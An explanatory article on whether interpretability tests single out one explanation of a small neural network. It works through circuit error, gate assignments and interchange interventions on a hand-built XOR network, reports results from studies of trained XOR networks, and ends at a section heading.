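# Counting the circuits and algorithms that fit a small trained neural network

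## How a small network is explained and how the explanation is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. A trained network is a long list of numbers. Researchers can read them all, but the numbers do not show how the network gets from an input to an output, so researchers look for an algorithm that explains it. An explanation consists of the algorithm (the "what") and the neurons and connections that carry out its steps (the "where"). To test an explanation, researchers run the chosen part of the network alone, or change values inside the network, and compare the result with what the explanation predicts.

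Passing a test is stronger evidence for an explanation if no rival explanation also passes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's tests rule out rivals. They trained miniature networks on logic functions, then listed and tested every candidate explanation of a given form. Their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, began a line of work. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) takes its premise from that paper, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which extends the question to pretrained language models, names it as the closest earlier study.

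### A network that computes XOR

The miniature networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of neural network. Their neurons are arranged in layers, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs match the training examples.

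XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two bits, a and b, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has only four possible inputs, but no single threshold neuron can compute it. A threshold neuron, the simplest type, outputs 1 when w₁·a + w₂·b reaches some threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The neuron must output 0 on (0,0), where the sum is 0, so θ must be positive. It must output 1 on (1,0) and (0,1), so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least θ. Then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the neuron also outputs 1 on (1,1), where XOR is 0.

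A lecture chapter, *The XOR Problem*, gives a version of this proof and a geometric proof. The geometric proof treats the four inputs as the corners of a square. The two corners where XOR is 0 lie on one diagonal and the two where it is 1 lie on the other. The diagonals cross, so no straight line can put one pair on each side. Of the sixteen logic functions of two bits, only XOR and its negation have this property. A single neuron can compute any of the other fourteen, so there would be no intermediate steps to explain.

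A network with one hidden layer can compute XOR. One hidden neuron can compute OR (at least one input is 1), another can compute AND (both inputs are 1), and the output neuron can fire when the OR neuron is on and the AND neuron is off. The following network works this way but has one more neuron than it needs. Its inputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1.

- h1 fires when a + b is at least 0.5, which makes it an OR neuron.
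- h2 fires when a + b is at least 1.5, which makes it an AND neuron.
- h3 fires when a + b is at least 0.5, exactly like h1.
- The output fires when h1 + h3 − 2·h2 is at least 0.5.

| a | b | h1 | h2 | h3 | h1 + h3 − 2·h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is XOR. This network is hand-built, not trained. Its weights are round numbers and its activations are all exactly 0 or 1, so a reader can check every test below on paper. It can illustrate a definition, but it is not evidence of what training produces. The duplicate neuron h3 is deliberate, because ordinary training scores a network on its outputs, and that score does not rule out two neurons doing the same job.

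Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) also explain their definitions on a network with handcrafted weights in *Causal Abstraction*, a theoretical paper that puts many interpretability methods into one mathematical language. Their network takes two pairs of shapes and outputs true if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and false otherwise. They also train a network on the same task, and remark that one cannot tell from its weights whether it uses the algorithm they had built in by hand.

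### Circuits and circuit error

The "where" of an explanation is a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that links its inputs to its output. Two masks define a circuit. The node mask lists the neurons to keep, and the edge mask lists the connections to keep between them. The hand-built network has three hidden neurons, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to keep or drop them. It has nine connections, six into the hidden layer and three out of it, so there are at most 2⁹ = 512 ways to keep or drop those.

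To test a circuit, researchers run it alone and count how often it departs from the whole network. Write N for the network, C for the circuit and X for the set of test inputs. The circuit error is

$$E(C) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\left[C(x) \neq N(x)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they agree. A circuit with zero error on the test inputs is a perfect circuit. The standard of comparison is the network and not the right answer: if the network gets an input wrong, a perfect circuit gets it wrong in the same way.

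If h2 is removed from the hand-built network, so that it contributes nothing to the sum, the remaining network computes OR. It differs from the full network only on (1,1), an error of 1/4. If both OR neurons are removed and h2 is kept, the output never fires, and the error is 1/2. If only h3 is removed, the sums on the four inputs become 0, 1, 1 and −1. The output is still XOR, so h1 and h2 with their connections form a perfect circuit.

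In the hand-built example, "taking out" a neuron always means setting its contribution to zero. Another common practice is to hold the neuron at its average activation, which for h3 is 0.75. The sum on (0,0) is then 0.75 instead of 0, so the output fires when it should not, and the same circuit has an error of 1/4. For real models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that setting neurons to zero and giving them values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. A circuit error therefore means little without knowing what replaced the missing parts.

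### Reading neurons as logic gates

A perfect circuit shows where the computation happens but not what it is. The next step is a gate assignment, a reading of each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activations. (Méloux and colleagues call this an interpretation.) In the hand-built network the reading looks obvious, because the activations are already bits. Trained neurons usually output a wider range of numbers, so somebody has to decide which of them stand for 0 and which for 1. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible input pairs. If 0 stands for 0 and 2 stands for 1, the neuron is an OR gate when an activation of 1 is read as 1, and an AND gate when it is read as 0.

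What keeps such readings honest is a consistency condition on the mapping, the rule that translates activations into bits. Consider a neuron v. Let **h** be the activations that arrive at it, $f_v$ the calculation the neuron performs on them, $g_v$ the logic gate that the explanation assigns to it, and τ the translation into bits. The mapping is consistent if, for the activations that every test input produces,

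$$\tau_v\left(f_v(\mathbf{h})\right) = g_v\left(\tau(\mathbf{h})\right)$$

The left side computes the neuron's output and then translates it into a bit, while the right side translates the inputs into bits and then applies the logic gate. Both routes must give the same bit. Mathematicians draw the two routes as the sides of a square and say that the square commutes when the results agree.

Some explanations can be ruled out immediately. Suppose we claim that h1 carries the value of the input a. The activation of h1 is 1 on both (0,1) and (1,0), but a is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the activation alone cannot determine a. Geiger and colleagues make the general point that the claimed match between an algorithm and a network fails if two inputs produce the same activations but the algorithm assigns them different values.

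Some other interpretations also meet the condition, though perhaps they should not. In the circuit made of h1 and h2, the output neuron is on when h1 is on and h2 is off, so it can be read as "h1 and not h2" or as "h1 XOR h2". The two gates differ only when h1 is off and h2 is on. No input produces that combination, because h2 is on only when both inputs are 1, and h1 is on whenever at least one is. The second interpretation is odd, since it explains how a network computes XOR by placing an XOR gate at its end, but it satisfies the condition on all four inputs. There are no other inputs to test, so distinguishing the two gates requires setting the neurons directly to h1 off and h2 on.

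### Interchange interventions

Researchers test an explanation with an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. They run the network on the source and record the activations of the chosen neurons. Then they run it on the base, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded values and let everything after them compute as usual. If the explanation is right, making the corresponding replacement in the algorithm should give the same output.

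For this the explanation has to begin with a candidate algorithm: a logic formula with named intermediate steps that computes the same function as the network. One candidate for XOR is

- P = a OR b
- Q = a AND b
- output = P AND NOT Q

A mapping then assigns each intermediate variable to a group of neurons and specifies which of their activations represent 0 and 1. Suppose P corresponds to h1 and h3 together, with both on meaning 1 and both off meaning 0, and take (1,1) as the base and (0,0) as the source. P is 0 on the source. Setting P to 0 while the algorithm runs on the base, where Q is 1, gives an output of 0. The matching change in the network sets h1 and h3 to 0 and leaves h2 at 1. The sum is then −2 and the output is also 0, so the network and the algorithm agree on this pair.

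The usual score repeats the comparison over all pairs. Atticus Geiger and co-workers proposed it in 2022 under the name interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. In the form that suits a small network, it is a plain average over every choice of base x and source x′:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{x' \in X} \mathbf{1}\left[N_{\Pi \leftarrow x'}(x) = A_{V \leftarrow x'}(x)\right]$$

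A is the algorithm, V is the variable under test, and Π is the group of neurons that the mapping assigns to V. The arrow means that the variable, or the group, takes the value it has on x′ while the rest of the computation runs on x. Four inputs give sixteen pairs of x and x′. The mapping of P to h1 and h3 passes on all sixteen, so its IIA is 1.

The IIA distinguishes the two gates that satisfied the consistency condition. Replacing the last line of the algorithm with "output = P XOR Q", while keeping the mapping, lowers the IIA to 15/16. The one failing pair is the base (1,1) with source (0,0), the only pair that forces the OR neurons off while the AND neuron is on. For this pair, the altered algorithm has P = 0 and Q = 1 and returns 1, but the network still returns 0.

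The original algorithm can also be tested with P tied to h1 alone. When the base is (0,1) and the source is (0,0), the algorithm sets P to 0 and returns 0. In the network, h1 turns off but h3 stays on, so the sum is 1 and the output stays at 1. The same happens with the base (1,0), and these two failures bring the IIA down to 14/16. Yet h1 and h2 form a perfect circuit when they run by themselves. These results are compatible because circuit error measures whether a part of the network is enough to produce the behaviour once the rest is removed, while IIA measures whether changing that part in the intact network changes the output as the algorithm requires. A duplicate elsewhere in the network can prevent that change.

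A high score below 1 can be weak evidence for a mapping. In four of the sixteen pairs, the base and the source are the same input, so the intervention changes nothing and the test only compares ordinary outputs. Geiger and colleagues note that IIA is the same as input-output accuracy in such cases. In several other pairs, the source gives P the same value as the base does. Even a mapping from P to a neuron with no effect on the output would score 11/16, or about 69 per cent. When a network is small enough to run every pair, there is little reason to accept less than a perfect score.

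If an algorithm has several intermediate variables, a test can change more than one at once, taking each variable's value from a different source input. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of variables changed. The shape-matching example of Geiger and colleagues has 81 possible inputs, so changing one variable gives 81², or 6,561, combinations of base and source, and changing two variables from separate sources gives 81³, or 531,441. For XOR, which has four possible inputs, the corresponding numbers are 16 and 64.

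Researchers use these tests in two strategies, which Méloux and colleagues call where-then-what and what-then-where on their conference poster. In the first, researchers find circuits that reproduce the behaviour and then interpret them as algorithms, using circuit error and the consistency condition. In the second, they list algorithms and then look for neurons that carry their variables, using IIA.

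### Identifiability

Whether such tests single out one explanation is what Méloux and colleagues call the question of identifiability, a term they borrow from statistics. A statistical model has parameters, and each setting θ of the parameters implies a probability distribution $P_\theta$ over the data one might observe. The model is identifiable if different settings always imply different distributions, or in symbols

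$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2$$

Suppose that y equals (α + β)·x plus random noise. With enough measurements of x and y, we can estimate the sum α + β as precisely as we like. But even infinitely many measurements would not let us determine α and β separately, because α = 1 and β = 4 predict the same data as α = 2 and β = 3.

In the borrowed sense of identifiability, an explanation takes the place of the parameters, and the results of the accepted tests take the place of the data. Explanations are non-identifiable when those tests do not single out one of them. There may be several places for one algorithm or several algorithms for one place, so Méloux and colleagues ask separately in their poster whether the "where" and the "what" are unique. The answer also depends on which explanations one admits. A mapping that may only separate low activations from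 high ones allows many fewer explanations than one that may apply any non-linear function to them.

The hand-built network is non-identifiable by circuit error, because h1 and h3 are copies and removing either one leaves a perfect circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simpler example, with one input bit, two internal nodes that each copy the bit, and an output that is the OR of the two copies. Either copy alone reproduces the behaviour, and so do both together. Requiring the smallest circuit that works rules out the version with both copies, but it leaves the two single-copy circuits tied, since they are the same size and behave identically. In the XOR network, the same rule leaves a tie between the circuit of h1 and h2 and the circuit of h3 and h2.

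The analogy with statistics is imperfect, because rival circuits can both be correct. At most one of the rival parameter settings can be true, since α cannot be both 1 and 2. But in the hand-built network, h1 and h2 suffice for XOR, and so do h3 and h2. It would be false to call either pair *the* circuit, meaning the only part of the network that can compute XOR. How much the number of surviving explanations matters therefore depends on whether they contradict one another, which cannot be determined from the number alone.

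### Why the networks are so small

Researchers cannot test every circuit in a large model, so they use heuristic searches. One such search removes components one at a time and keeps each removal that leaves the behaviour intact. On the hand-built network, a search that tries h1 first will remove it, can then remove nothing more, and will return h2 and h3. A search that tries h3 first will return h1 and h2. Each run returns one circuit and does not reveal that another exists. If two teams find different circuits, a sceptic can reasonably say that one of the searches went wrong, or that a better method would have led both teams to the same circuit.

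When researchers test every candidate of a given form on every possible input and more than one passes, the cause can't be an unlucky starting point or a shortage of data. The number of explanations depends on the network, the tests and the class of candidates. XOR suits this purpose well because it has only four possible inputs, so researchers can test them all. The statistician's definition similarly sets aside sampling error by assuming unlimited observations.

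The method works only on very small networks. The hand-built network requires testing at most 512 edge masks on four inputs, or 2,048 runs, which a laptop finishes immediately. With six hidden neurons instead of three, there are 18 connections and 262,144 masks. A network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each is still tiny by the standards of modern AI, but it has 130 connections and about 10³⁹ masks, far too many for any computer to test.

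Researchers can be certain they have counted every explanation only in networks much smaller than the ones people most want to understand. A language model has billions of weights, learns from text rather than a truth table, and may organise its computations quite differently from a network with a handful of neurons. One counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee, so an exhaustive count on XOR can show that the accepted tests do not guarantee a unique explanation, but not how often they fail to give one in larger models.

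## Circuit-first search: testing every subnetwork

Méloux and colleagues run the circuit-first search in two stages, looking first for perfect circuits and then for every gate assignment of each one. They count the circuits (the "where") and the gate assignments (the "what") separately because a single circuit can have many assignments.

### Running each circuit alone

The first stage has three steps.

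1. List every circuit in the network.
2. Delete everything outside the circuit and run what remains on the test inputs, as if it were a complete network.
3. Keep the circuit if its circuit error is zero.

The circuit keeps its weights from training, with no retraining to make up for the missing parts. The test inputs are pairs of bits, sometimes with a little random noise, and the right answer for a noisy pair is the XOR of the two rounded values. A single disagreement with the trained network disqualifies a circuit. Since the trained network computes XOR perfectly, a circuit that always agrees with it does too.

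### The nine perfect circuits of the hand-built network

The hand-built XOR network is small enough to search on paper. Its neurons h1 and h3 have a threshold of 0.5, h2 has a threshold of 1.5, and the output fires when h1 + h3 − 2·h2 is at least 0.5.

The nine connections allow 512 edge masks, but many of these masks describe the same circuit. If a hidden neuron has no connection to the output, its input connections don't matter. A hidden neuron that receives no input never fires in this network, so removing it changes nothing. The search therefore has four options for each hidden neuron: keep both input connections, keep only the one from a, keep only the one from b, or remove the neuron. Three neurons with four options each give 4³ = 64 circuits, including the empty one that always outputs 0.

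Any perfect circuit needs h2 with both of its connections. If h2 loses either one, it never fires, because a single input is at most 1 and the threshold is 1.5. Without h2, nothing lowers the sum on (1,1). If h1 or h3 keeps any connection, it fires on (1,1) and the output wrongly fires too. If neither keeps a connection, the output never fires, which is wrong on (0,1) and (1,0).

With h2 intact, the circuit always gets (0,0) and (1,1) right. No neuron fires on (0,0). On (1,1), h2 subtracts 2 from the sum while h1 and h3 add at most 2, so the sum never rises above 0. On (1,0), h1 or h3 must fire, so at least one of them must keep its connection from a. On (0,1), at least one must keep its connection from b. Together, h1 and h3 must therefore cover OR. For each of a and b, the connection can be kept by only h1, only h3, or both, which gives 3² = 9 perfect circuits.

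| Inputs kept by h1 | Inputs kept by h3 | Connections in the whole circuit | Contains a smaller perfect circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | neuron removed | 6 | no |
| neuron removed | a, b | 6 | no |
| a | b | 7 | no |
| b | a | 7 | no |
| a, b | a | 8 | yes |
| a, b | b | 8 | yes |
| a | a, b | 8 | yes |
| b | a, b | 8 | yes |
| a, b | a, b | 9 | yes |

Every row also includes h2 with its two inputs and its connection to the output. The last row is the whole network, which trivially agrees with itself.

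Of the 55 circuits that fail, 33 get one of the four inputs wrong and 22 get two wrong. A search that tolerated one error in four would therefore accept 42 circuits instead of 9. A search over all 512 masks without merging duplicates would count 17 perfect circuits instead of 9, because each of the two perfect circuits with a missing neuron appears under five different masks.

Some of the nine circuits compute XOR in different ways. When h1 keeps both inputs and h3 is absent, h1 computes OR, and the output neuron fires if h1 is on and h2 is off. When h1 keeps only a and h3 keeps only b, each copies its input, and the output neuron, rather than h1, combines a and b. The output neuron's sum is a + b − 2·(a AND b), which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four inputs.

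### Whether size can settle the choice

Researchers generally prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, so one might hope to settle the matter by choosing the smallest. But "smallest" has several meanings. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, from weakest to strongest. For circuits that already reproduce the network, they are:

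- *Quasi-minimal*: there is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit.
- *Locally minimal*: removing any single component breaks it.
- *Subset-minimal*: removing any group of components breaks it.
- *Cardinally minimal*: no other working circuit has fewer components.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the difference between locally minimal and subset-minimal circuits with a toy network whose output is the XOR of six internal nodes and always equals the second input, x₂. One node carries x₂, and two others both carry x₁. These three nodes form a working circuit, because XOR-ing x₁ with itself gives 0 and leaves x₂. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal. But the x₂ node also works alone, so the circuit is not subset-minimal. A search that tests one removal at a time can stop at the three-node circuit without finding the one-node circuit inside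 it, because reaching that circuit requires removing both copies of x₁ together.

We can apply the same definitions to the nine perfect circuits, treating each connection as a component. All nine are quasi-minimal, since removing a connection into h2 always breaks the circuit. Four are both locally minimal and subset-minimal. In these four, each input goes to exactly one of h1 and h3. Only the two circuits with six connections are cardinally minimal, and exchanging the labels h1 and h3 turns one into the other. Only one circuit meets this strictest definition in the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, but two meet it here, and we can't use size to choose between them because they are the same size.

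Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is reason enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation, and they report that sparsity did not single out an explanation in their experiments. In the hand-built network, a search for the smallest circuit would prefer six connections to seven and so miss both circuits in which h1 and h3 copy separate inputs. These two circuits differ most from the intended design.

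### Assigning gates layer by layer

The second stage takes one perfect circuit at a time and works from the inputs towards the output. When the search reaches a neuron, it has already translated the activations of the neuron's parents, which are the neurons that feed it, into bits. It lists the combinations of bits that can arrive from the parents and the activation that each combination produces. Then it tries every boundary that separates lower activations from higher ones. Each boundary gives a truth table, with activations above it read as 1 and those below it as 0, and the table identifies a logic gate.

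If a neuron has more than one possible reading, the search branches and follows each one into the next layer. A branch ends when a neuron has no possible reading because no boundary separates its activations for different combinations. Each branch that reaches the output is one gate assignment.

The hidden neurons of the hand-built network cause no branching, since their activations are exactly 0 or 1 and there is only one place to put the boundary. Trained neurons are less tidy. Méloux and colleagues print all the gate assignments for one circuit in a trained XOR network. It has two neurons in the first hidden layer, two in the second, and the output neuron. Call the first-layer neurons u1 and u2. Both have their highest activation on (0,0), a middling one on (0,1) and (1,0), and their lowest on (1,1). Each therefore allows two boundaries:

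| Neuron | Lower boundary | Gate | Higher boundary | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | −0.003 | NAND | 0.321 | NOR |
| u2 | 0.230 | NAND | 0.693 | NOR |

NAND is the negation of AND, so it is 0 only on (1,1). NOR is the negation of OR, so it is 1 only on (0,0). The lower boundary puts three of the four inputs on the 1 side, and the higher boundary puts only (0,0) there.

Two boundaries for each of two neurons make four combinations, but only two of them can compute XOR. If both neurons are NAND gates, then (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) all produce the bits 1 and 1. XOR is 0 on the first of these inputs and 1 on the other two, but later gates must give the same output for all three because they receive the same bits. If both neurons are NOR gates, (1,1) produces the same bits as (0,1) and (1,0), which also rules out XOR. One neuron must therefore be a NAND gate and the other a NOR gate, but either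 neuron can be either gate. The same neuron can be a NAND gate in one valid explanation and a NOR gate in another, with no change to the network.

The second layer branches again. When u1 is NAND and u2 is NOR, the second-layer neurons v1 and v2 each have two possible boundaries. With its boundary at 0.151, v1 is 1 only on (0,0) and (1,1), which fits the gate "u1 implies u2". With its boundary at 0.397, v1 is 1 only on (1,1), which fits "not u1". The boundaries for v2 are 0.777 and 0.987. Choosing 0.397 for v1 and 0.777 for v2 fails because both neurons then only separate (1,1) from the other inputs, so the output cannot distinguish (0,0) from (0,1).

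The finished tree has 24 gate assignments, 12 for each way of dividing NAND and NOR between u1 and u2. Some of them differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of bits that no input produces. For example, one assignment reads the output neuron as "not v1", which gives the formula

$$\neg\left(\neg(a \wedge b) \rightarrow \neg(a \vee b)\right)$$

Since "p implies q" is false only when p is true and q is false, this is a roundabout way of writing "at least one, but not both". In this reading, the output ignores v2. Under another assignment with all the same boundaries, the output is "v2 and not v1", so it depends on v2. Méloux and colleagues count these two assignments as separate explanations.

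### Why the search undercounts

The search follows two conventions that lower its totals. One is that higher activations always stand for 1, which avoids counting trivial relabelings. Swapping 0 and 1 on an intermediate neuron and renaming the affected gates turns any valid gate assignment into another consistent one. The circuit with 24 assignments has four intermediate neurons, so allowing these swaps would multiply its total by 2⁴ = 16, giving 384.

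The other convention ties each gate to a single neuron, which excludes some nontrivial explanations. For example, in the hand-built network, the gate-assignment search cannot express the mapping that ties P = a OR b to h1 and h3 together, because it must give each neuron its own gate and the algorithm has only one OR. Trained networks may well spread one step over several neurons, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such cases.

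The printed list also omits some gates that would fit. None of the 24 assignments places an XOR gate or its negation, XNOR, inside the circuit. But when u1 is NAND and u2 is NOR, XNOR describes v1 at the boundary 0.151 as well as "u1 implies u2" does. The consistency condition would allow XNOR here, so the total depends partly on the choice of which gates to consider.

### Results for two trained networks

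Méloux and colleagues give full circuit-first results for two individual XOR networks. Both have two hidden layers of three neurons each, but their weights differ, so the numbers for one network do not apply to the other.

| | Network in the main text | Network in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Gate assignments in total | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Average per perfect circuit | 535.8 | about 1,936 |

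The search of the appendix network covered circuits of every size, without the limit on dense circuits that keeps the larger experiments manageable. The circuit with 24 gate assignments comes from this network.

The 85 can be compared with the number of possible circuits. A network of this shape has 6 connections into the first hidden layer, 9 between the hidden layers and 3 into the output. These 18 connections allow 262,144 edge masks. As in the hand-built network, many masks contain neurons with no path from the inputs or no path to the output, and excluding those masks gives a smaller count. Each first-layer neuron in a circuit must keep at least one of its two inputs, which it can do in 3 ways, and at least one of its three outgoing connections, which it can do in 7 ways. That makes 21 options, or 22 including its absence. A second-layer neuron is present exactly when a first-layer neuron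 connects to it, so it adds no further options. The three first-layer neurons therefore give 22³ = 10,648 circuits, or 10,647 without the empty one.

If Méloux and colleagues merged duplicates in the same way, fewer than one candidate in a hundred had zero circuit error, compared with nine in 64, or about 14 per cent, in the hand-built network. Even with such a strict test, 85 circuits passed because there were so many candidates. Wider hidden layers add candidates very quickly, and *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up study on small Boolean networks, also finds more equivalent circuits as the layers widen.

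The network with fewer perfect circuits has more than twice as many gate assignments. This can happen because the number of gate assignments for one circuit grows exponentially with the circuit's size, so a few large circuits can account for most of the total. The example with 24 assignments, far below the average of about 1,936, is among the twelve sparsest of the 59 circuits. The averages are therefore poor estimates for a typical circuit, and even worse for the small circuits that a researcher would prefer to interpret.

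A diagram of the paper's main-text experiment shows 85 circuits and "25 unique abstractions", while the accompanying text reports an average of 535.8 gate assignments per circuit and a total of 45,543. The average and total are consistent, since 85 × 535.8 is 45,543, but the 25 is hard to reconcile with them and the text does not mention it. Even 25 is well above one, so the conclusion that several explanations pass the tests does not depend on which number is right.

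### What deletion tests

A perfect circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call this a sufficient circuit. They distinguish it from the set of neurons shared by all minimal sufficient circuits, and from the neurons whose removal from the network in its current configuration breaks the whole network's behaviour.

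In the hand-built network, every minimal sufficient circuit contains h2, and the network fails without it. The network still works if either h1 or h3 is removed, but not if both are. h3 contributes to the sum on three of the four inputs, but a researcher who found only the circuit of h1 and h2 might conclude that h3 does nothing.

A neuron left out of a perfect circuit can still be necessary in the whole network. Suppose the hand-built network had two more hidden neurons, h4 and h5, which both fire whenever a is 1, and that h4 adds 3 to the output sum while h5 subtracts 3. The two always cancel, so the network still computes XOR, and h1 and h2 still form a perfect circuit. But if we delete only h4 from the whole network, nothing cancels h5, and the answer on (1,0) changes from 1 to 0. Running h1 and h2 alone doesn't reveal this dependence, because it removes h4 and h5 together.

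To find out what the rest of the network can do, one has to remove the circuit and keep the remainder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score circuits in a language model in both ways. Let m be any measure of how well the behaviour survives, N the whole network, C the circuit, $\overline{C}$ everything outside it, and ∅ the network with every component ablated. In simplified notation, the two scores are

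$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A low completeness score means that little of the behaviour remains once the circuit is removed. Arora and colleagues hold the missing parts at their average activations, but the same formulas work with deletion.

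For the hand-built network, let m be the share of inputs with the right answer. The whole network scores 1. With every hidden neuron deleted, the network always outputs 0, which is right on two of the four inputs, so it scores 1/2. The circuit of h1 and h2 scores 1, so its faithfulness is 1. Removing this circuit leaves h3, which computes OR and is right on three of the four inputs. The completeness is therefore (3/4 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 1/2, meaning that removing a perfectly faithful circuit still leaves half of the network's improvement over an empty network. Circuit error reflects only faithfulness.

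Deletion can also change what the surviving neurons compute. In the perfect circuit where h1 keeps only its connection from a, h1 carries exactly the value of a, but it does not do so in the network that the circuit is supposed to explain. Circuit error does not reveal this difference because it compares only outputs.

Adolfi and colleagues report the criticism that zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement for a neuron's value and can misrepresent how the neuron works in the context of the whole network. Hadad and colleagues explain that a neuron may never have been at zero during training, so the rest of the network may never have been trained to handle that value.

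The value used to replace a missing neuron's activation can change the number of perfect circuits. If we only keep or drop whole hidden neurons, the hand-built network has eight circuits. Under deletion, three of them are perfect, namely the whole network, h1 with h2, and h3 with h2. If we instead hold missing neurons at their averages (0.75 for h1 and h3, 0.25 for h2), only the whole network is perfect. The smaller count does not make averaging the better test. Averaging sets h3 to 0.75, a value it never takes on any input, whereas deletion sets it to 0, its normal activation on (0,0). Adolfi and colleagues consider deletion defensible in at least some cases, and it is the natural test for someone who wants a smaller network that runs by itself.

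Explaining the original network requires more. Méloux and colleagues suggest that leaving part of a network out of an explanation should have a causal justification. Tests that restore the deleted parts can supply some of that evidence, but *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post from a series on choosing between circuits, reports that such tests still do not settle which connections to choose.

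## Algorithm-first search: testing every candidate formula

The algorithm-first search starts with a formula and keeps the network whole. Méloux and colleagues list formulas that compute XOR, then look for neurons that behave like each formula's intermediate steps under interchange interventions.

### Listing the formulas

Méloux and colleagues build candidate formulas from the inputs a and b using AND, OR and negation, nested up to a fixed depth. They keep every formula whose truth table matches the target. For XOR at depth 3, this gives 56 formulas. Without a depth limit the list would be infinite, because putting two negations in front of any formula gives a longer one that computes the same function.

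All 56 formulas give the same outputs on all four inputs, so ordinary runs can't tell them apart. They differ in their intermediate steps. Here are two ways to compute XOR:

- P = a OR b, Q = a AND b, output = P AND NOT Q
- R = a AND NOT b, S = b AND NOT a, output = R OR S

Suppose the base is (0,0). The first algorithm returns 1 whether P takes its value from (0,1) or (1,0). The second returns 1 if R takes its value from (1,0), but 0 if R takes it from (0,1). Interventions can therefore distinguish algorithms that give the same output on every input. Neurons that carry R must distinguish (1,0) from (0,1), while neurons that carry P must have the same effect for both.

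### Placing the steps on neurons

The search then tries to place each formula in the network.

1. Name the formula's intermediate steps.
2. Assign a group of neurons to each step.
3. Compute the IIA over the pairs of base and source inputs.
4. Keep the mapping if its IIA is 1, unless a smaller mapping inside it also has an IIA of 1.

A mapping is perfect if its IIA is 1. A perfect mapping is minimal if no other perfect mapping uses only some of its neurons for the same steps. Only minimal mappings count, because adding an idle neuron to a group doesn't change the output, and every perfect mapping would otherwise be counted again with that neuron included. When neither of two groups contains the other, both can count. For example, one neuron in the first hidden layer may carry OR and another in the second layer may pass it on, and each can count separately.

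This search is broader than the circuit-first search, which gives every neuron its own gate, because it can match a step to a group of neurons. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons has six hidden neurons, so there are 63 non-empty groups for a single step. For two steps whose groups may not overlap, there are 602 ways to choose both groups, few enough for a laptop to try them all.

Computing the IIA doesn't require a boundary between activations that mean 0 and activations that mean 1. The algorithm receives a bit from the source, while the network receives the source's activations unchanged, including any other information they contain. This matters for one of the results below.

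### The search on the hand-built network

In the hand-built network, h1 and h3 are identical OR neurons, h2 is an AND neuron, and the output fires when h1 + h3 − 2·h2 is at least 0.5. We can search this network by hand for the algorithm with P = a OR b and Q = a AND b.

The first placement puts Q on h2. If the base is (0,0), h1 and h3 are off, so the output is 0 whether or not h2 is on. The algorithm also outputs 0, because P is 0. On the other three bases, h1 and h3 add 2 to the sum. A source of (1,1) turns h2 on, which lowers both the sum and the output to 0. Any other source leaves h2 off and the output at 1. The algorithm gives the same outputs, so this placement scores 16/16.

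For P, there are only two kinds of source, because OR is 0 on (0,0) and 1 on the other three inputs. The table shows, pair by pair, why P scores 14/16 on h1 alone and 16/16 on h1 and h3 together.

| Base | Source | Required output | P on h1 alone | P on h1 and h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) | any other | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | (0,0) | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| (0,1) | any other | 1 | 1 | 1 |
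| (1,0) | (0,0) | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| (1,0) | any other | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | any other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row marked "any other" stands for three pairs, so the table covers all sixteen. The two entries in bold are the only failures.

Of the seven non-empty groups that the three neurons can form, only h1 with h3 scores 16/16 for P, and only h2 alone does so for Q. The algorithm therefore has exactly one perfect mapping in this network, and that mapping is minimal.

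The circuit-first search found nine perfect circuits in the same network. One consists of h1 and h2, although h1 alone does not carry OR in the whole network. Redundancy raises the number of circuits, but here the algorithm-first search finds only one place for OR, spread over both copies.

The algorithm with R = a AND NOT b has the right truth table, but it has no perfect mapping, whichever hidden neurons we assign to R. Each hidden neuron has the same activation on (0,1) as on (1,0), so copying any group of them from either source has the same effect. A perfect mapping would need the effects to differ, because R is 0 on (0,1) and 1 on (1,0).

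### Results for the two trained networks
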